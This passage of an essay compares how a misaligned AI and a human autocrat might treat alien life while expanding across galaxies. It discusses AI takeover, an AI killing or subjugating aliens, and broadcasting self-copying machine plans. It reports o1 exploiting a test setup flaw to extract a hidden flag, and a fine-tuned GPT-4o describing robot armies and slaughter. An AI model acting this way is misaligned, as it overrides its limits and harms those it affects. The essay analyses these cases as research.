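It would have to work extremely well. Suppose each colony's AI has an independent one-in-a-million chance of turning against the ruler. With one colony in each of the 116 million galaxies that slow probes could reach, he should expect about 116 rebellions. For a 99 percent chance of no rebellions, he would need to reduce the risk to about one in 11.5 billion per colony. Identical copies, however, would probably all stay loyal or all have the same flaw, so their risks would not be independent. Because each copy could overpower its colony, he might lose everything outside the solar system to a single flaw. Forethought sees no complete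 solution. Using many different designs makes a shared flaw less likely, but makes it more likely that at least one design is bad.

Identical copies of an AI do have one advantage, because each could work out what the other would do in a given situation. A forum post, *far coordination*, points out that a computation gives the same answer in Andromeda as on Earth, and suggests that distant parties could use this to coordinate without communicating. But the copies would still face different situations, and neither would know what the other had seen.

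The autocrat's AI already obeys him on Earth, which is some evidence that his methods of controlling AI work, but there he can watch, question and correct it. An AI in Andromeda that met something its orders didn't cover would wait five million years for an answer, so it would have to act on its own idea of what he would want. If that idea were slightly wrong, some aliens in the autocrat's path could still face a misaligned AI.

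The autocrat could avoid the guesswork by sending copies of himself. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a scenario in which Stalin makes every member of the Politburo, the army and the police a copy of his mind, or of an AI that closely imitates it. Such a regime might last forever, but only if the copies cooperated. Each copy may well want to be in charge, as Stalin did, and would know that the others may want the same.

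A misaligned AI must also keep its colonies loyal, but this may be easier for it. It is already software, so it can copy itself without first having to turn a human brain into a program. It may also not care who is in command. If its goal is to have more paperclips, a copy that makes paperclips in another galaxy serves that goal, and neither needs to command the other. Autocrats who want power for themselves have the most to fear from distance. A zealot is closer to the AI's position, because a faithful colony serves his cause even if it doesn't obey him.

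### The Ming fleets and the European crowns

Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming emperors of China sent seven expeditions under the admiral Zheng He to Southeast Asia, India and the coast of East Africa. The fleets were among the largest the world had seen. Then the court ended the voyages, and no other power in China could continue them. Europe had no such central authority. After the king of Portugal turned him down, Columbus went to Spain, and after his first voyage neither crown could risk leaving the ocean to the other.

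An autocrat who ruled all of Earth would be in the position of the Ming court. If he decided against expansion, no rival could take up the plan. He might also be cautious for fear of his own commanders, as Roman emperors had to worry that a general who conquered new provinces would return popular and with a loyal army. AI commanders would remove that worry if they really had no ambitions.

The comparison with the Ming is limited because the Ming did have rivals, and historians cite the cost of defending the northern frontier against the Mongols as one reason the voyages ended. Zheng He's fleets also mostly sought trade and tribute, so the court was not giving up an overseas empire. Like the autocrat, a misaligned AI would have no rivals on Earth, so a lack of competition alone does not make the autocrat less likely than the AI to expand.

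The most important difference is that every new emperor had to fund the fleets. The Yongle emperor, who launched the voyages, died in 1424, and his successors were free to end them. If he had been able to launch ships that built more ships wherever they landed, nobody could have called them back. In an autocracy where power passes from one ruler to another, only one ruler would have to launch such ships for the expansion to continue. If a single ruler lived forever, or locked in his wishes, whether the autocracy expanded would depend on what that one person wanted.

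### Do terrible societies spread less?

Soares has suggested that the worst societies may be the least likely to spread. He argues that many ways of suppressing debate and moral progress also cripple science, and that others involve an ideology that looks to the past. He was discussing a future he considers almost impossible, in which humanity never builds superintelligence. An article on Econlib, an economics website, goes further, arguing that a centralized, authoritarian society could not develop or sustain the technology for interstellar travel.

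The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space, so authoritarian governments can at least begin exploring space. It later fell behind and collapsed, which fits the claim that such governments have trouble keeping up. But both arguments assume that discoveries come from people who are free to think and trade. If AI does the research, an autocrat can silence human scientists and still get starships. He might also take power after AI has already invented most of the technology he needs.

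Only Soares's point about ideology holds up. A ruler who wants to restore an imagined past, or to keep his people exactly as they are, may have no interest in expanding into space even if AI made it possible. But not all terrible ideologies are like this, and a regime devoted to conquest or conversion would have strong reasons to expand.

### Which rulers would aliens actually meet?

Some autocrats would expand and others would not, and the same is true of misaligned AIs. Aliens in other galaxies would meet only the ones that reached them. Buhler builds his thesis on this kind of selection. Values better suited to expansion will be over-represented among the agents that end up with the most space. An agent that values spreading for its own sake will probably get farther than one that worries about polluting space.

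Suppose, for illustration, that 70 out of 100 possible autocrats would stay home, while only 20 out of 100 possible misaligned AIs would. The rest expand at either 0.5 or 0.9 of the speed of light, and each of the faster ones covers 5.8 times the volume of a slower one in the same time.

| | Stay home | Expand at 0.5 of light speed | Expand at 0.9 of light speed | Total volume covered | Share of that volume covered by the fastest |
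|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 autocrats | 70 | 20 | 10 | 78 | 74% |
| 100 misaligned AIs | 20 | 40 | 40 | 272 | 85% |

In this example, an AI is four times as likely as an autocrat to be one of the fastest expanders at the start. On a living world that one of these rulers reaches, the chance that the ruler is one of the fastest is 85 percent for an AI and 74 percent for an autocrat. The gap is much smaller there because the reluctant autocrats never arrive. The AIs still reach more worlds, since they cover about three and a half times as much space. With different numbers, the autocrats could expand further than the AIs, for instance if most autocrats were zealots and most training accidents produced goals that were easy to satisfy.

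Buhler is unsure how strong the selection is. If nearly everyone colonizes first and pursues their real values later, few values will lose out. He cites Carl Shulman's argument that agents who want to fill the universe with happy people would colonize almost as much of it as "Locusts", who want only to spread. A commenter on Buhler's post adds that if good engines are easy to build, even mildly expansionist civilizations will travel at close to the speed of light, leaving the most expansionist ones with little advantage. In both cases, the rulers who reached aliens would have expanded about as far as one another, even if their reasons for expanding were very different.

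Selection can also happen within a civilization, and Buhler expects it to be much stronger there unless early lock-in prevents it. He quotes Hanson's older argument that, far from home, the colonists at the leading edge will mostly value whatever keeps them there, because those who care about other things fall behind. An autocrat whose lock-in held would prevent this. If it failed, his colonies would compete with one another and could expand faster and farther than he wanted. There would be little time for such competition if probes flew straight to their targets, but colonies that spread one star at a time would go through thousands of generations, and by the end the original ruler might have very little influence on the values at the frontier.

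## What would a misaligned AI do to weaker alien life?

A misaligned AI that reached other galaxies would probably have gone there for matter and energy. If one of its probes arrived at a star with a living planet, the AI would want the star and might not care about the life there. The inhabitants' survival would depend on whether the AI had any reason, however small, to leave them alone.

### Life that is in the way

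In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humans would still kill them because it would take anything that yields more energy than collecting it requires. It could take the biosphere as well as the asteroids and the Sun. Soares is responding to the common objection that the AI could get everything it needs from asteroids and empty space.

Life is worth very little as fuel. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the living matter on a square meter of Earth would release about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. If so, burning the whole biosphere would yield what the Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second. A star's light provides far more energy, and a Dyson swarm that took all of it would kill everything on the planet that lives on light. Microbes deep underground that live on chemical energy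 could survive until the AI took the planet's rock as well.

An alien civilization would face a danger that microbes would not. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that an AI would find it easier to kill them than to protect itself against whatever they built next. The same reasoning applies to aliens who have computers, or who might invent them in a thousand years. Even an AI with a goal it could fully satisfy might have this motive, because it would still want to protect itself. A commenter on Soares's essay replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every person using a trivial share of its resources. That would keep the aliens alive but subjugate them for as long as the AI lasted.

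The AI might not have to travel to do harm. It could broadcast plans for a machine that seemed useful but was really a copy of itself, and the radio signal would arrive sooner than any probe. This would only work on aliens who had radio telescopes and were careless enough to build a machine from a stranger's plans.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky discuss the fate of aliens on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They include a parable Soares wrote in 2023, in which AI engineers reassure one another. One doubts that the AI will be obsessed with a single thing. Another points out that humans would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy people, which would look just as obsessive to a machine that wanted titanium cubes. An engineer replies that the AI's values may at least be complicated,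 and that this is good news for anyone who likes complexity.

At that moment their AI becomes superintelligent. It burns humanity and the biosphere for fuel, strips the Sun of hydrogen and spreads at nearly the speed of light. It tears apart other stars, including some with young civilizations around them, and burns the aliens and their children too. Then it fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures perform strange dances, because these satisfy drives it picked up in training. Nobody is there to watch the shows, though they are certainly complex, since no two puppets ever speak the same words.

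Soares's parable assumes an AI that wants all the matter it can get and doesn't care about aliens, so it isn't evidence that any of this would happen. It is still an answer to people who expect any sufficiently intelligent successor to make the universe more interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would welcome a future full of strange civilizations, including a few that cared nothing for variety. But they argue that anyone who wants many kinds of minds to flourish cannot hand all the power to a mind that would leave no room for the rest, which they call a "cosmic paradox of tolerance." The same reasoning applies to handing all the power to an intolerant human.

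### Reasons to leave something alive

Even an AI that cared only about paperclips might find alien life useful to study. If it expected to meet powerful aliens one day, it would want to know what aliens tend to be like, and it could learn something about this from every world where life began independently. It would therefore have a reason to spare microbes as well as civilizations. That reason would weaken as it studied more worlds, because it would probably learn much less from the thousandth microbial world than from the first. For many purposes, it could also keep samples and recordings and use the planet for something else.

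*Epistle to the Successor*, which addresses a future superintelligence directly, argues for keeping the original ecosystem. An AI that is about to turn planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, so it can't yet know what it will later wish it had kept. It might be able to bring back an ecosystem it had destroyed, but this could take more resources than sparing it. The argument is strongest if living worlds are rare and hard to reconstruct from samples.

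A misaligned AI that found aliens interesting might still treat them badly. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, warns that an AI which valued humans as objects of fascination or as relics would probably treat them horribly. An AI that wanted aliens as specimens would likewise have no need to let them live as they please.

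Trade offers weaker aliens even less protection. Economists have known since Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives an example in which Freedonia needs 26 hours of labor to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes more of the buns and Sylvania more of the hot dogs, and they then trade, they can have the same meals for 25 and 45 hours. But this assumes both countries will go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after people invented cars, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and many were slaughtered. An AI that could do more with the aliens' sunlight than they could would gain more by taking it than by trading.

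*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, also from the book's website, adds that a human and an AI playing chess together now do worse than the AI alone. If that holds for most work, the AI would have no reason to buy aliens' labor. But it would also have no use for slaves, so it would lack one of the oldest human reasons for keeping conquered people alive and miserable.

Soares thinks it plausible that a misaligned AI would record humans' minds before killing them, and later sell the recordings to aliens who cared about them. It could do the same with any weaker aliens it found. But it might not meet a buyer for hundreds of millions of years, and by then the weaker aliens would already have lost their world.

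The AI might also worry that a stronger civilization would punish it for killing weaker ones. It could not be certain that no such civilization was watching, or that it would never meet one. If sparing a planet meant giving up one part in 100 billion of everything the AI hoped to own, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1 percent of its holdings as punishment would be an equal expected loss. But a stronger civilization might instead prefer that the AI leave no potential rivals behind. Unless the AI had some reason to think that stronger civilizations were more likely to prefer mercy, the two fears could cancel out.

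### The cost of sparing a star

A large galaxy like the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If an AI left one star system alone in each such galaxy, it would give up about one part in 100 billion of the galaxy's resources. Across 116 million galaxies of that size, the spared stars would amount to about a thousandth of one galaxy.

The AI could spare life and give up even less by taking nearly all of the starlight and leaving a gap for the living planet. Yudkowsky puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The AI would also have to keep waste heat from its swarm of collectors from cooking the planet, so it would give up somewhat more than that, but still very little.

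| How common living worlds are | Share of resources lost by sparing each whole star system | Share of starlight lost by leaving a gap for each planet |
|---|---|---|
| One per galaxy | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 220 billion billion |
| One star in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,200 trillion |
| One star in a thousand | 1 in a thousand | 1 in 2.2 trillion |
| One star in ten | 1 in ten | 1 in 22 billion |

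If one in ten stars had microbes living around it, an AI that left all those systems alone would give up a tenth of all resources. It would accept that loss only if it cared strongly about life. It could give up far less by sparing only the inhabited planets and taking everything around them, but any civilization that later evolved on one of those planets would have nowhere to expand.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who criticized Soares's essay in a comment, thinks the main drawback for the AI of sparing humanity would be delay. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI's early industrial growth by something more like a month than a year. He estimates that killing everyone would gain the AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its eventual resources. Sparing aliens should usually cause less delay, because a probe that came across a living world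 could build its factory at the next star, while the whole expansion has to wait for the first factories around the Sun.

### Would slight kindness be enough?

The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky was writing. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is equivalent to $77.18 of that fortune. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77.18, but he will not send it to a stranger merely because he can afford it. Yudkowsky's point is that an AI would not give up even a small amount of sunlight unless it valued what that would achieve, at least a little.

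Christiano accepts this but thinks many AIs would want it a little. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he says most societies would spend far more than that on things such as protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects most minds to have messy preferences that leave room for some concern about creatures they meet. Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

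In the wider debate over whether an AI takeover would kill everyone, some people object that an AI might care slightly about something without devoting even a tiny share of its resources to it. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI might like a living world slightly more than a dead one, but like a star system's worth of paperclips more than either. It would then take every star it reached, even if it already owned ten billion billion others.

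Defenders of slight kindness instead define caring as a willingness to set aside a small share of what one has, however much that share could achieve if used elsewhere. People often behave like this. Few would kill their neighbors for land, however large the plot, and most who refuse do so without working out what the land is worth. So the disagreement is partly about how an AI's motives would fit together, which nobody knows yet.

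If an AI's goal has diminishing returns, caring slightly about alien life could also be enough for the AI to spare it. Suppose the first galaxy's worth of resources has a value of roughly 1, so that one star system is worth 10⁻¹¹, and the AI values a living world at only 10⁻¹⁵. An AI with an open-ended goal always gains 10⁻¹¹ by taking the star, so it never spares a living world. For an AI whose goal has logarithmic value, the gain shrinks to 10⁻¹¹/(1 + R) once it has R galaxies, so with more than about 10,000 galaxies it would rather keep the living world. If it expected to end up with millions, it would have reason to spare life from the beginning. An AI with the satiable goal described earlier would spare life after acquiring ten galaxies, unless it saw the inhabitants as a threat.

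An AI with a small preference for preserving a living planet might still destroy its inhabitants while making it tidier, more beautiful or more productive. Soares notes that humans trying to preserve nature might redesign it to stop wild animals suffering, and he expects that an AI that preserved "humanity" would keep a version altered to suit its own taste. For similar reasons, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same website as the parable, rejects the idea that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time must be 95 percent nice.

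Most of this debate concerns humans, and aliens would be safer than humans in some ways and less safe in others. Christiano thinks an AI takeover would be most likely to kill humanity in one of two ways: rival AIs might fight a war in which they had to grab resources quickly, or an AI that was still weak might need to remove people who could stop it. Neither reason would apply to an AI that had already won and encountered a weaker civilization far from any rival.

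But any kindness the AI had might not extend to aliens. Developers train AI on human writing and reward it for pleasing humans, so it might care only about humans. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, warn that an AI which cared only about humans, or about minds similar enough to theirs, could be indifferent to the suffering of all other minds. Such an AI might keep everyone on Earth comfortable while destroying every alien world it reached.

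Another commenter on Soares's essay is more hopeful, suggesting that an AI that absorbed human culture might learn a general respect for the boundaries of beings that can be wronged, including octopus people. This respect would lead the AI to avoid harming any octopus people that already existed, but not to want to create them. It would probably not extend to unfeeling microbes, so if most alien life is microbial, the AI's curiosity would protect more of it than its kindness would.

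### Captured and simulated minds

An AI could also do worse than kill alien life. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, suggests that it might take samples, keep specimens and run laboratory experiments before it destroyed a planet's life. It would want to understand brains, ecosystems and societies, and simple models might not be enough. Tomasik cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to run every step. To learn how common civilizations are, an AI might simulate many planets and see what evolved on them.

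If those simulations were detailed enough, the creatures in them might feel pain. Bostrom calls mistreating such minds "mind crime". Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI could rerun the whole history of life on Earth to estimate how often civilizations arise, and so repeat all the suffering of its wild animals. An indifferent AI would not do this out of cruelty, but it would not spend resources to prevent the suffering.

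Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. With a billionth of that capacity, an AI could run 10¹⁶ minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today. An AI that killed a planet of ten billion aliens in a moment could therefore cause far more suffering by simulating them afterward than it had by killing them.

There are reasons to expect less harm to aliens from simulations. Tomasik doubts that anyone could simulate a planet exactly with a computer smaller than the planet, so he expects an AI to simulate the important parts in detail and the rest crudely. Crude simulations might contain no sentient beings, and philosophers disagree about whether even a perfect simulation would. Many of the simulated creatures would also be invented. They would be victims if they could suffer, but only copies of real aliens would clearly count as alien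 life that the AI had met.

The AI's own workers might suffer too. Robots that learn to avoid damage might feel something like pain, and Sotala and Gloor argue that an AI with no concern for suffering would build them that way if doing so got the work done. Tomasik thinks a paperclip maximizer might need few such minds, because a finished factory can run on simple, repetitive steps. He worries more about an AI whose goals are close to human ones but slightly wrong. Such an AI might fill galaxies with miserable people while pursuing a faulty version of human happiness.

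### What tests of AI models have found

Tests of existing language models give some evidence of how hard the models push to finish a task and how they regard weaker creatures, but no experiment can show how an AI in control of a galaxy would treat its inhabitants.

Yudkowsky describes a security test in which OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into a program on another computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network and found that a setup mistake gave it access to the system that ran the test's programs. It tried to diagnose the broken program, failed to fix it, and started a new copy with an added command that printed the hidden text. Yudkowsky argues that training AI to solve harder and harder problems will by default produce AI that pushes past obstacles like this. The test supports his claim about persistence,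 but it is weak evidence about whether an AI that had one galaxy would want a second, because the task had an end and o1 took only what it needed to reach it.

Animals are the closest thing to weaker alien life that researchers can ask a model about. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,003 items about the treatment of animals. The models usually recognized statements that discriminated against animals because of their species, but seldom condemned those statements. They often made excuses for harming farm animals but refused to do so for other animals. When asked to choose, they were more likely than human participants to save one human over several animals. But they tended to favor an animal if it had greater mental abilities than the human.

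If an AI kept those attitudes after taking power, an intelligent alien civilization might have some protection, but alien livestock would have very little. Whether it would keep them is very uncertain, because the models were only answering questions and had nothing to gain from any animal's death. Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to conduct with AnimalHarmBench, which measures whether a model's answers would make harm to animals more or less likely. They used 1,850 questions from Reddit and 2,500 that they generated to cover 50 kinds of animals. The results differed significantly between models and between kinds of animals, so AIs may not all pick up the same attitude from human text.

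Further training can also remove a model's apparent kindness. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the retrained model gave one answer that included a robot army and the mass slaughter of its opponents. Training did not have this effect when the examples included a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something about what sort of character writes insecure code for people who trust it.

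### Cruelty and sympathy learned from people

A human tyrant might also want a robot army and dead opponents, and the model probably got the idea from human writing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity in such models that strongly affected whether they gave misaligned answers. The researchers called it a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, the same pattern was most active on the words of morally questionable characters. They could also undo much of the misalignment by training the model on a few hundred good examples.

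These findings weaken the case that a misaligned AI would have no human qualities. If its goals grew out of human text, it might have learned human cruelty, and Soares's parable of the indifferent machine would then be too optimistic. It might equally have learned sympathy. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice?* includes the observation that human values run from Buddha's to Stalin's, so an AI that inherited a mix of them could end up anywhere in between. It also includes the question of how many of your own children would have to face starvation before you killed a dog for meat. People's sympathy gives way when something else matters enough to them, and an AI with an open-ended goal might see every unused star as a loss large enough to outweigh its sympathy for aliens.

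A misaligned AI might also behave acceptably even if its motives remain strange. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, compares AI motives with image-recognition programs. Tricks that would not fool a person can fool these programs, so they evidently don't see as people do, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than humans behaving acceptably despite strange motives.

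The tests can't show which of these a ruling AI would be, because more training or the AI's own reflection on its goals could change what it learned from people. If it kept the tyrannical behavior it learned, it might treat aliens much as a human despot would.

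## What would a human autocrat do to weaker alien life?

An indifferent AI would kill aliens because they lived on matter it wanted. A human autocrat might do that too. He would probably have no stronger motive on most living worlds, where the only life would be microbes, which few people could hate. But he might also want something from the aliens themselves, such as their worship or their company. That could save them or leave them worse off than if he had killed them.

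### Harms that need a living victim

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, a survey of risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, separates suffering inflicted on purpose from suffering that is a side effect of another goal. Factory farming is a side effect, because farmers want cheap meat and would be just as happy if chickens felt nothing. Most of the harm an indifferent AI did would also be a side effect, while a human ruler could also do harm on purpose.

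A ruler whose machines worked better than any alien would have little economic reason to enslave aliens, but he might do it for the pleasure of having subjects. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) notes that Hitler, Mao, Stalin and most other dictators put enormous resources into personality cults. Such a ruler might not be satisfied with praise from machines he had built to praise him, and praise from a conquered civilization could be closer to genuine admiration.

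A religious or political zealot would want aliens to share his beliefs. He would have to keep them alive, but he would suppress their religions and politics, and he might kill those who refused to convert. With advanced AI, he could raise their young himself or alter their brains. If the aliens' existence contradicted his doctrine, he might get rid of them rather than change it.

An autocrat could take revenge only on aliens able to defy him, such as a civilization that shot down one of his probes. If he wanted to collect living exhibits, he would take animals as readily as intelligent aliens, and he might look after them well but never let them go.

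Protecting or befriending aliens also requires an interest in them. An AI that studied aliens only to predict other aliens would learn less from each new world. A human autocrat can be curious for no further reason, so the thousandth living planet might still delight him. He might also take an interest in aliens because he was lonely.

A ruler who enjoyed cruelty could want only a limited amount of it. If he spent an hour on each victim, day and night for a hundred years, he would harm fewer than 900,000. He could not enjoy the pain of aliens in Andromeda until a recording arrived 2.5 million years later. A spiteful ruler would be more dangerous because he values suffering for its own sake, whether or not he sees it, so he would gain from filling each additional world with it.

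### Who ends up with absolute power?

Several of the worst dictators were personally cruel. According to Althaus and Baumann, Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men behind the 1944 attempt on his life hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that Hitler loved the film.

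Psychologists group such tendencies into the "Dark Tetrad": Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness without guilt) and sadism. Althaus and Baumann argue that people with these traits often crave power and may be better at getting it. A sadist who ruled with obedient AI would have nobody left to restrain him.

Althaus and Baumann caution that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that ideology or political instability might explain the atrocities better than personality does. They also list autocrats who ruled fairly well, including Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Juan Carlos of Spain. But Marcus Aurelius inherited his throne and Juan Carlos was Franco's chosen successor, so we can learn little from these two about people who seize power.

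Dark traits are common enough that people who have them could make up a large share of autocrats, if they were much more likely than others to seize power. *What is malevolence?*, an overview of research on these traits, puts psychopathy at 2 percent or more of the general population. It also cites a study of more than 37,000 people in which over 16 percent agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. Agreeing with that statement doesn't show that someone would torture anyone, so suppose that only 2 percent of people would be dangerously cruel with absolute power. If they were five times as likely as others to seize it, they would make up about 9 percent of those who did. At 20 times as likely, they would make up 29 percent, and at 100 times, 67 percent.

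The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks that becoming a global dictator selects for Machiavellianism, sadism and similar traits. A commenter on one of his posts replied that a takeover using AI might select for different traits, because it could depend less on political maneuvering and the will to dominate people, and more on technical understanding and a sense of how much is at stake. The commenter thought the winner's values might be no worse than the average person's, but had a low opinion of those too.

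How far this reply holds depends on how the autocrat takes power. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how a head of state could deploy military robots that obey him personally, and how an AI company could use its own systems to overthrow a government. The head of state has already gone through political selection. A company's chief may have had less practice at dominating people, but Althaus and Baumann cite studies suggesting that dark traits might also be unusually common among business leaders.

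How a human autocrat treated aliens would depend heavily on which dark trait he had. A callous man who took no pleasure in pain would treat them much as an indifferent AI would, while a sadist would want to keep some of them alive to hurt them. *Reimagining malevolence* points out that personality researchers have mostly failed to separate sadism from psychopathy. So even if we had good evidence that dictators have dark personalities, we would not know how many of them are sadists.

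### Does contempt for people extend to other species?

Psychologists have surveyed ordinary people about foreigners and animals, though nobody can survey autocrats about aliens. In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) built a six-statement questionnaire to measure speciesism, the tendency to give a creature less moral weight because of its species. One statement is "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to." They gave the questionnaire to 242 American adults, along with tests of other attitudes.

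One of those tests measured social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. The last column shows how much of each link remained after Caviola and colleagues controlled for it. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Attitude or trait | Correlation with speciesism | After allowing for social dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Social dominance orientation | 0.42 | |
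| Sexism | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Racism | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Homophobia | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Empathic concern | −0.46 | −0.31 |

The link between racism and speciesism disappeared, which suggests that the two go together because both appeal to people who like hierarchies. Anyone who makes himself sole ruler of Earth presumably likes hierarchies. Althaus and Baumann also note that people with dark traits tend to score higher on social dominance. Low empathy was separately linked to speciesism, so a ruler who lacked empathy would be a danger to other species even if he had no strong views about rank.

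Larger surveys have found weaker links. Jaeger (2024), in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, used answers from 56,759 people in 46 European countries. Those who did not want a neighbor of another race had 1.28 times the odds of agreeing more strongly that humans were meant to rule over nature. In a group where half the people would otherwise agree, that raises the share to about 56 percent. The odds ratio fell to 1.22 after Jaeger allowed for age, education, religion and other differences. Among 1,566 Dutch people, prejudice against immigrants correlated only weakly (about 0.08 to 0.22) with attitudes and habits concerning meat.

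We can't predict what one man would do from links this weak. According to *What is malevolence?*, Hitler was a vegetarian for moral reasons and tried to put his colleagues off their meat at dinner by describing how animals were slaughtered. He hated particular groups of people, and aliens would not belong to any of them. A ruler might also see an alien civilization very differently from a herd of cows. But its intelligence may not be enough to earn his respect, since Caviola and colleagues found that people value some species less even when beliefs about intelligence and sentience are taken into account.

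### Would human concern keep widening?

Soares's parable had an AI burning alien children for fuel, but he does not expect humanity's distant descendants to be cruel to aliens, even aliens too weak to fight back. People have come to care about a wider range of others as they have gained power and knowledge, and he thinks they did so by developing virtues they already had.

Soares traces those virtues to an accident of evolution. Early humans depended on others outside their families and could not calculate exactly which favors would benefit them, so they evolved a broad sympathy. They then advanced too quickly for natural selection to narrow that sympathy again. Soares imagines humans growing fond of ant-people who would gladly murder them and are peaceful only because they can't. If the ant-people were about to wipe out a weaker species, he would want humans to bargain for its survival.

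Factory farming counts against this view. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites figures showing that the number of land animals killed for meat each year grew from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. If people's concern widened in those decades, it did not prevent this growth, perhaps because the meat was cheap and the animals were out of sight, as aliens in another star system would be.

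Soares is also describing a humanity that has built well-aligned AI and has had plenty of time to mature. An autocrat might have such AI without a mature society. MacAskill argues that people make moral progress partly by having to defend their views in public, which a dictator never has to do. Concentrated power also leaves nobody to trade with. Suppose a million people shared control of space and one in a thousand cared about alien life. Those thousand people could trade with the others to have living worlds left alone, and they would need to offer little if such worlds were rare. If one person drawn from the same population ruled alone, the chance that the ruler cared would be only one in a thousand.

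The commenter who disagreed with MacAskill about selection also disputes this, arguing that a wise enough dictator could use AI to create new ways to test his own moral beliefs, and that persuasive AI might ruin public debate even in a free society. An autocrat's extrapolated values, meaning what he would want if he knew more and had reflected longer, might well be kinder than his present ones. But nobody could make him reflect. Although some people with dark traits dislike them, others approve of them, and reflection might only make a man who approved of his cruelty more consistent in it.

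### Would anyone rescue alien animals?

A ruler who cared about aliens might want to help them rather than leave them alone. The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, likes the idea but doubts that humanity would carry it out. Nobody has found any such animals, and most alien life may be more like bacteria or plants. Environmentalists would want to protect alien habitats from interference, and other people might not spend the energy unless they also planned to mine the planet.

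Tomasik thinks humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilization, though he admits that people prefer the morals they grew up with. He still thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that human expansion would cause more suffering than it prevented. Colonists might take Earth's animals to new planets, run detailed simulations of nature because they found it beautiful, or simulate pets and laboratory animals. Most of the victims he has in mind would be creatures that humans had brought or made, so his estimate doesn't measure harm to aliens.

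An autocrat could ignore environmentalists and use as much energy as he liked. If he pitied animals, he could order a rescue that no democracy would approve. But if he decided that their lives held more pain than pleasure and that he couldn't change this, he might sterilize their planet out of compassion.

### Would his motives last until he met anyone?

Hitler and Stalin are poor guides to how a human autocrat would treat aliens, because humans may not meet any for millions of years. The early end of Hanson and colleagues' estimate for meeting another expanding civilization is 200 million years from now, and meeting weaker civilizations might also take millions of years if they are as rare as the same model suggests. Two hundred million years ago, the ancestors of humans were small early mammals. After that much time, today's distrust of foreigners would affect how humans treat aliens only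 if a ruler had locked it in.

Lock-in of the ruler's values could last through a journey to a nearby planet but fail long before a meeting with more distant aliens. The table assumes a small, constant chance each century that lock-in fails. The first three journeys are at half the speed of light.

| When the ruler's machines meet the life | Years from now | Chance his values still hold, if the risk is 1 in 100,000 per century | Chance if the risk is 1 in a million |
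|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival at K2-18 b | 250 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| On arrival at the far edge of the Milky Way | 150,000 | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| On arrival in Andromeda | 5 million | 61% | 95% |
| At Hanson's earliest date for expanding aliens | 200 million | about 1 in 500 million | 14% |

The autocrat's personality would therefore matter most for life in the Milky Way, and that life is probably mostly microbial. Intelligent aliens in distant galaxies would be in danger from him only if his lock-in were close to perfect.

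Even perfect lock-in might not preserve his xenophobia. A ruler who writes laws for his AI to enforce forever will probably have humans in mind, and a law based on his contempt for some ethnic group would not cover aliens. But a general law, such as one forbidding any independent power to exist, would apply to every civilization the AI found. If he lived forever and kept making the decisions himself, the result would be harder to predict, because nobody knows what millions of years would do to a human mind.

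### Would AI advisers soften his wishes?

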